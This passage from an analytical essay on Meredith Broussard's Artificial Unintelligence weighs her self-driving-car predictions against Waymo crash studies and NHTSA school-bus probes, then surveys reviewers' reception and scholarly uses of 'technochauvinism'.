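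In Chapter 8, Broussard gives several reasons to doubt self-driving cars. Streets are unpredictable, and programmers can't foresee everything a car will meet. A car that hands control back in an emergency needs a driver who is paying attention. Someone also has to decide whom a car should protect when a crash is unavoidable. Her predictions appear in the introduction and in the chapter's title, "This Car Won't Drive Itself," which is the bluntest of them. She also writes that the technology "still fundamentally doesn't work as well as a human brain," that the "cyborg future is not coming anytime soon," and that a self-driving school bus is "guaranteed to crash."

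The chapter title was wrong within a few years. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo says that by June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. These cars are Level 4 on the industry's scale, so they need no supervision under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area. A Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere, doesn't exist.

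How well automated vehicles drive is harder to measure. The best independent evidence comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the nonprofit Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It used the crash reports that federal rules require operators of automated vehicles to file. Those reports include scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't mention, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

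The researchers counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers on similar roads in the same areas would have had about 200, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. The judgments are subjective, and the operators wrote the descriptions, but Waymo's rate would still have been lower if the researchers had missed half of the reportable crashes. Its cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often, and other drivers rear-ended them 40 percent less often. This is evidence against the idea that Waymo's cars merely shift crashes onto the people behind them.

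The advantage varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives rates 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven little, the rate was 4 percent higher. The study covered no freeways, and its mileage figures came from Waymo.

In its own analysis of crashes through June 2026, Waymo reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. Company researchers chose the method, but they publish the list of crashes so that others can check it.

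Injury figures probably make robotaxis look somewhat safer than they are, because many of the cars have nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 percent of driverless crashes in the federal data involved a car with no passenger aboard. Allowing for this removed about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often crashes injured someone. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on the operator's account of a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than for human drivers.

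So the comparison with the human brain no longer holds for avoiding crashes on the streets where Waymo operates. It was fair when the book came out, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. It still holds for some systems. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in simulation and on a track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. No other company publishes enough mileage for IIHS to calculate its crash rate, so Waymo's record is weak evidence about its competitors.

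Broussard's point about unpredictable streets has lasted better, and the clearest evidence for it involves school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing red lights while children get on or off. In October 2025 the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus. Waymo had updated the software on every affected car by November 17 and announced a recall in December.

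Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a software fix, and on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after the update, but the total isn't public. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) says that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, and its recall filing reported no collisions. NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January, causing minor injuries.

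Human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses. Jim Harris (2026) cites an estimate, based on a survey of bus drivers, of 43.5 million illegal passes a year in the United States. Comparing them with robotaxis would require knowing how many stopped buses each had encountered. But the robotaxis' mistake is strange in a way that fits Broussard's argument. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, describes a defect that could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping for it. Waymo had hundreds of millions of miles of experience and tried to correct this specific, well-understood error, but it recurred.

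Her worry about handing control back to a driver has also held up. IIHS warns that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous, that attention fades, and that many drivers trust the system too much. Waymo addressed the problem by removing the driver. This complicates Broussard's own remedy of keeping a human in the loop, because a driver supervising Autopilot is one. Whether a person improves a system depends on the task that person is given. Human review worked for Bailiwick because a reporter has days to check a lead and wants to find something, whereas a driver may have a second or two to react after an hour in which nothing happened.

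Fewer crashes mean fewer choices about whom to save, but crash statistics can't show which choice is right. Broussard writes (p. 144) that Mercedes programmed its cars always to save their occupants, and imagines one swerving into children at a bus stop to avoid a tree. Daimler, which then owned Mercedes, had disputed that claim in 2016, saying that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives.

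The prediction about school buses was never testable as she worded it, because it has no date or mileage and any vehicle, even one with a human driver, will crash if it runs for long enough. There has also been little chance to test driverless school buses. A French company began testing a driverless school shuttle in Florida in 2018, but Education Next's *In the News* reports that NHTSA stopped the trial because the agency had not approved that use. Some parents in California now send their children to school alone in Waymos, often breaking the company's age limit. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, argues that pupils need an adult with them for reasons that have little to do with driving. That is a better argument for keeping the bus driver than the claim that a driverless bus is sure to crash, because it would apply even if the bus never crashed.

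## How did reviewers and scholars receive the book?

Reviewers mostly liked the book, including Broussard's doubts about driverless cars. Wilson, writing in May 2018, thought that two recent deaths, of a Tesla driver in California and of the pedestrian in Arizona, made chapter 8 more relevant. He suspected that Google's self-driving car would "go the way of Google Glass," the computerized glasses that Google had stopped selling to the public in 2015. Google's project had by then become Waymo, and both his forecast and the chapter's title proved wrong. Wilson also called this the best book he had read about computers and the problems of technochauvinism, a word Broussard had just coined, and he wanted someone to force-feed the book to every programmer in the world.

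### Explanation, style and the right reader

The reviewers agreed most about Broussard's skill at explaining things. Gilbey, who taught computer science at Aberystwyth University, wrote that Broussard's experience as a coder gave the book a depth of understanding that some other titles lacked. He complained that many new books on AI promoted it with something close to religious fervor. He said Broussard's book gave "a real sense of travelling with a friend." He found her account of hackathons honest about both the social and technical sides of start-ups, and thought the book deserved to become a classic.

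Guthro assured librarians that Broussard's caution was "not Ludditism." Howard Doughty (2020), in a *Book Review* for The Innovation Journal, similarly argued that Broussard was hardly a technophobe or a romantic, since she had written software at Bell Labs and the MIT Media Lab.

Reviewers disagreed about who should read the book. Heath thought it best suited to people with some background in coding, although others could follow the broader ideas. Aggarwal thought that more scientific readers might find the technical explanations too simple. Guthro recommended it to almost everyone, including policymakers, computer science students and the general public.

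Heath and Aggarwal can both be right, because some parts of the book are harder than others. The *Titanic* chapter is most useful to readers who have written a little code but never trained a model. Readers who have never programmed will probably skim its Python, and people who build models professionally will learn little from it.

Aggarwal accepted that simplicity was part of the book's purpose, but among the omissions she named was any explicit discussion of transfer learning, in which programmers adapt a model trained on one task to another. That omission turned out to matter because, within months of publication, researchers were using the method to build language models that could handle many tasks after a single round of general training. A reader who knew about it would have been better prepared for software that fits neither "narrow" nor "general" AI.

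None of these reviewers questioned the book's definition of GOFAI or asked how well its *Titanic* model performed on passengers outside its training data. Gilbey was the only one teaching computer science, and he was writing a short notice for a general academic audience. The reviewers' praise is good evidence that Broussard explains clearly, but weaker evidence that her explanations are correct.

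### Was she fair to the technology industry?

Altschuler thought the critique would have been far more persuasive if Broussard had examined some of the benefits of digital technology. Broussard partly addresses these benefits in the book. In the introduction, she hopes readers will enjoy "the many ways tech can and does enhance our world," and her own reporting software did work that would have taken a person with a notepad months. Doughty credits her with presenting real efficiencies alongside jobs that computers do badly.

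But Altschuler had asked Broussard to examine the benefits, and one favorable sentence doesn't do that. In the conclusion, as he quotes it, she blames the way people have used digital technology for harms ranging from identity theft to the election of Donald Trump. Since she advises people to pick the right tool, she should spend some time on cases where the computer works better than a serious alternative.

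Altschuler also rejected what he took to be Broussard's advice to stop imagining computers' role in the future. She answers this criticism better in the introduction, where she writes that computer scientists are nearly always happy to discuss the hypothetical possibilities of general AI, and objects to people confusing what they imagine with what they have.

Aggarwal found the tone sometimes moralistic and thought the book blamed Silicon Valley too much for social injustice. Her example was Broussard's claim that the Valley's drug culture had fueled the national opioid crisis. The history of the crisis supports Aggarwal's criticism, since prescription painkillers started it in the 1990s, heroin and illicit fentanyl later made it worse, and some of the worst-hit places were in Appalachia, far from Silicon Valley. Altschuler reports a narrower claim, that technochauvinists' activities make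 it easier to distribute drugs. Online drug markets such as Silk Road support this narrower claim, but it explains a much smaller part of the crisis.

Heath, by contrast, wished Broussard had gone further in criticizing standardized tests and the habit of reducing education to numbers. The chapter does make the tests look bad, since it reports that graders gave a correct number only half marks. But Broussard took the exam for granted and asked what schools needed to prepare pupils for it. Her cost estimate is useful to a district that has to give the test, though it doesn't help anyone decide whether the district should, so Heath's objection stands.

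Two reviewers also attributed to Broussard views that her own words don't quite support. Altschuler wrote that she insists self-driving cars will never be safe, but her forecast in the introduction was about the near future, which leaves room for later success. His reading is still understandable, given her prediction about the school bus and, according to Heath, her description of the push for self-driving cars as a public health crisis.

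Aggarwal's error is clearer. She wrote that for Broussard the true "unintelligence" lies in humans who rely too heavily on computation, but Broussard was referring to the computer. Doughty was more accurate when he said Broussard's main argument was about a fault in human expectations, since people can expect too much of a machine without being stupid.

### Two prizes

In 2019 the Association of American Publishers gave the book its PROSE Award in computing and information sciences. The Society for the History of Technology gave it the Sally Hacker Prize, which honors scholarship that reaches readers outside universities.

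In its prize citation, the Society for the History of Technology praised Broussard for showing that the reality of AI had never matched its public promises, and that inflated claims hurt workers, who keep hearing that AI will soon do their jobs. The prize committee stressed how much human labor goes into training these systems and correcting racist or sexist results. It wrote that companies had often used cheap existing databases when they could have paid people to train the systems better. The committee saw AI as much like earlier technologies, except perhaps in how easily it scales and how uncritically people view it.

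The historians' reading differs from that of most reviewers, who wrote about computers' limits and Silicon Valley's attitudes and gave labor a sentence or two. The historians also valued Broussard's use of the past to explain a current dispute. Their judgment that AI had always fallen short of its promises was reasonable in 2019, after several cycles of hype and disappointment. Their point about labor has held up better, since AI companies still pay large numbers of people to write and rate examples.

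### What scholars did with the word

In her 2025 commentary, Broussard reported that Google Scholar showed 375 scholarly publications using the term "technochauvinism," a respectable number for a seven-year-old word. The total is a weak measure of influence, though, because papers that mention the idea in passing count as much as papers built on it.

Writers have also stretched the meaning of "technochauvinism". Data & Society's *Tech Colonialism Today* applies the word to an "ideology of superiority" that technology companies produce, and ties it to a small, fairly homogeneous group of people. The Living Library's glossary entry, *Technochauvinism*, treats the "chauvinism" as a deliberate reference to gender inequality in the industry. Broussard has widened the term too, writing in her second book that technochauvinism became the culture of police departments that used CompStat, a system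 for managing officers by crime statistics. The fault there was faith in numbers, which doesn't require computers.

Jennifer Cobbe, a researcher at Cambridge, used Broussard's word "technochauvinism" as the title of a 2022 policy brief for Sciences Po, a university in Paris. *Technochauvinism*, Sciences Po's announcement of a talk on the brief, outlines her argument that calling a technology "better" than people at a task is a subjective judgment. The choice of measure is subjective, but once people agree to count crashes, for example, the count is objective.

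Cobbe's other argument, which goes beyond Broussard's mathematical limits, is that technologies are social products, so many will come out of the same economic circumstances that caused the problems they are meant to solve. This is a good reason to ask who is selling a product and what they gain. It doesn't prove that the product will fail, since a company that cares only about profit can still make a medicine that works.

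In *Critical Technical Awakenings* (2021), Maya Malik and Momin M. Malik studied how people with technical training come to doubt a purely technical view of social problems. They listed Broussard's "technochauvinism" with other labels for that view, including Evgeny Morozov's "solutionism," Kentaro Toyama's "tech commandments" and Ben Green's "tech goggles." They wrote that all of these labels emphasize something about the view's arrogance and absolutism, and the differences among them didn't matter for their purposes.

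They matter a good deal to Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, who gives each idea a separate job in a cycle:

1. Through "tech goggles," a person sees a social issue as a technology problem.
2. Solutionism narrows the search to a single fix.
3. Techno-chauvinism justifies the choice by ranking technology above the alternatives.
4. If the fix seems to work, it strengthens a near-religious faith in technology, Toyama's "cult of technology," and the person reaches for the goggles more readily next time.

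The scheme is tidy and gives Broussard's term a precise place. Pérez-Urbina then analyzed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, coding them sentence by sentence for and against the doctrine. The executives' views varied widely and became more polarized after ChatGPT appeared, while enthusiasm for technological answers generally rose. One common tactic was to admit a risk and then propose more technology as the remedy. The variety usefully corrects the idea that the industry's leaders all think alike. But counting statements in published texts can't show whether one belief leads a person to the next, so the cycle remains a hypothesis.

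Pérez-Urbina also defines the techno-chauvinist more strictly than Broussard does in her commentary, as someone firmly convinced that technology is the best solution to any problem, whatever the context. Few people would meet that standard. The paper adds that techno-chauvinists believe technology can fix any problem, which makes techno-chauvinism nearly a synonym for solutionism.

### Does it add anything to "solutionism"?

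Ben Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines solutionism as the expectation that technology can solve all social problems. Broussard's milder definition is about how technology compares with the alternatives, and a person can hold either belief without the other. The summer camp with the online form, for example, wasn't trying to solve a social problem. Conversely, an entrepreneur might expect an app to cure loneliness and still think friends would do it better.

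The comparison deserves its own term because people can test it by trying the computer and the alternative on the same job. But Broussard wasn't the first to supply one. Ali, in *What is Techno-Fundamentalism?*, quotes a 2006 definition by the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan that already ranks invention above other methods, since it includes "the sense that invention is the best of all possible methods." Broussard mainly added the hint of male self-regard in "chauvinism" and a book of worked examples.

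Adam Thierer made the sharpest criticism of the term "technochauvinism" on Technology Liberation Front, a blog that campaigns against government regulation of the internet. *Is It Techno-Chauvinist Anti-Humanist to Believe in the Transformative Potential of Technology* (2018) responds to a Wall Street Journal column by Christopher Mims that quoted Broussard contrasting technology with "the people-based solution." Thierer called this a "nonsensical dichotomy." He argued that people make technology to solve problems, so technological solutions are people-based solutions. He saw the term as another variant of "technological determinism," the old idea that technology drives social change.

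He is right about the wording. If technology is any application of knowledge to a task, as he defines it, then the board book that Broussard prefers for a toddler is technology too. Her examples still hold, because most of them compare a computer with something else that people made or did. The welfare caseworker and the automated benefits system, for example, are both human arrangements, but clients experience them differently.

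The charge of determinism fits less well, because someone can believe that technology drives history and still hate where it is going, which is hardly chauvinism. Thierer conceded that some enthusiasts claim too much for technology and that others should call them out when they do.

Newer work doesn't always use Broussard's term "technochauvinism," even where it would fit. *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers* (2025) uses "technosaviourism," the belief that technologies can solve major social problems, and notes that this often goes with a belief that the people who control technology, not governments, should make the big changes. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), on the use of language models in emergencies, comes very close to Broussard's argument but uses Morozov's older term, "solutionism." It warns that simpler methods would probably solve many of the problems that vendors sell AI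 to fix, and recommends training and employing professional interpreters ahead of high-tech substitutes, especially when nobody can guarantee that the technology is safe.

### Classrooms, Congress and a second book

Most of the evidence for the book's wider influence comes from Broussard's commentary, which she wrote as a doctoral candidate with a reason to list successes. She writes that the book has become a core text in data ethics classes internationally, and that she gave more than 200 talks and interviews in six years. Some University of Pennsylvania students who had read it tried to turn her textbook software into a commercial product for school districts, but she doesn't say whether any district bought it.

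She also reports speaking at United Nations headquarters in 2019 and testifying twice before a US House of Representatives task force on AI. The first hearing, in October 2019, concerned cloud computing and financial data. At the second, in October 2021, she discussed discrimination and the auditing of algorithms. That same month she joined a workshop on an AI risk framework being drafted by a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Several NIST employees told her that the book had helped them get up to speed. The hearings are on public record, but she names no law or rule that changed because of her testimony. A primer could plausibly have the more modest influence of helping officials understand a subject.

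Her talks led to an appearance in *Coded Bias*, a 2020 documentary about racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and to another book. Curious why chapter 6 drew so many questions, she read more of the history of science and began to study bias directly. *More Than a Glitch* (2023) argues that racism, sexism and ableism in software often aren't passing errors. Broussard distinguishes a glitch, a blip programmers can dismiss, from a bug, a lasting fault they ought to fix. She asks whether some of these harms are part of how the systems work.

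In one of Broussard's cases, Detroit police arrested Robert Julian-Borchak Williams for robbery after a facial recognition system misidentified him. In another, the International Baccalaureate, which awards a secondary school diploma, used an algorithm to assign grades, and Broussard says that lower-income students lost college places or credit as a result. She also ran her own mammograms through an open-source cancer detection program, which worked, though not in the way she had expected.

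Magazines including *WIRED* and *TIME* published excerpts. Broussard cites *WIRED*'s monthly readership of 30 million, but that figure covers all of the magazine's readers, not only those who read the excerpt.

Broussard describes *More Than a Glitch* as more critical than *Artificial Unintelligence*, and its remedy is harsher. In the first book, she advises people to choose the right tool. In summarizing the second, she writes that the answer is to root out algorithms that single out certain groups in the first place, not to make technology more inclusive. This remedy suits some of her cases better than others. Police could use face matching to watch a neighborhood they already watch too closely, and making the system more accurate would only make the surveillance more effective. But if a cancer detector works badly for some women because its makers trained it on too few of them, those women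 would be better off with a more inclusive program than with none.
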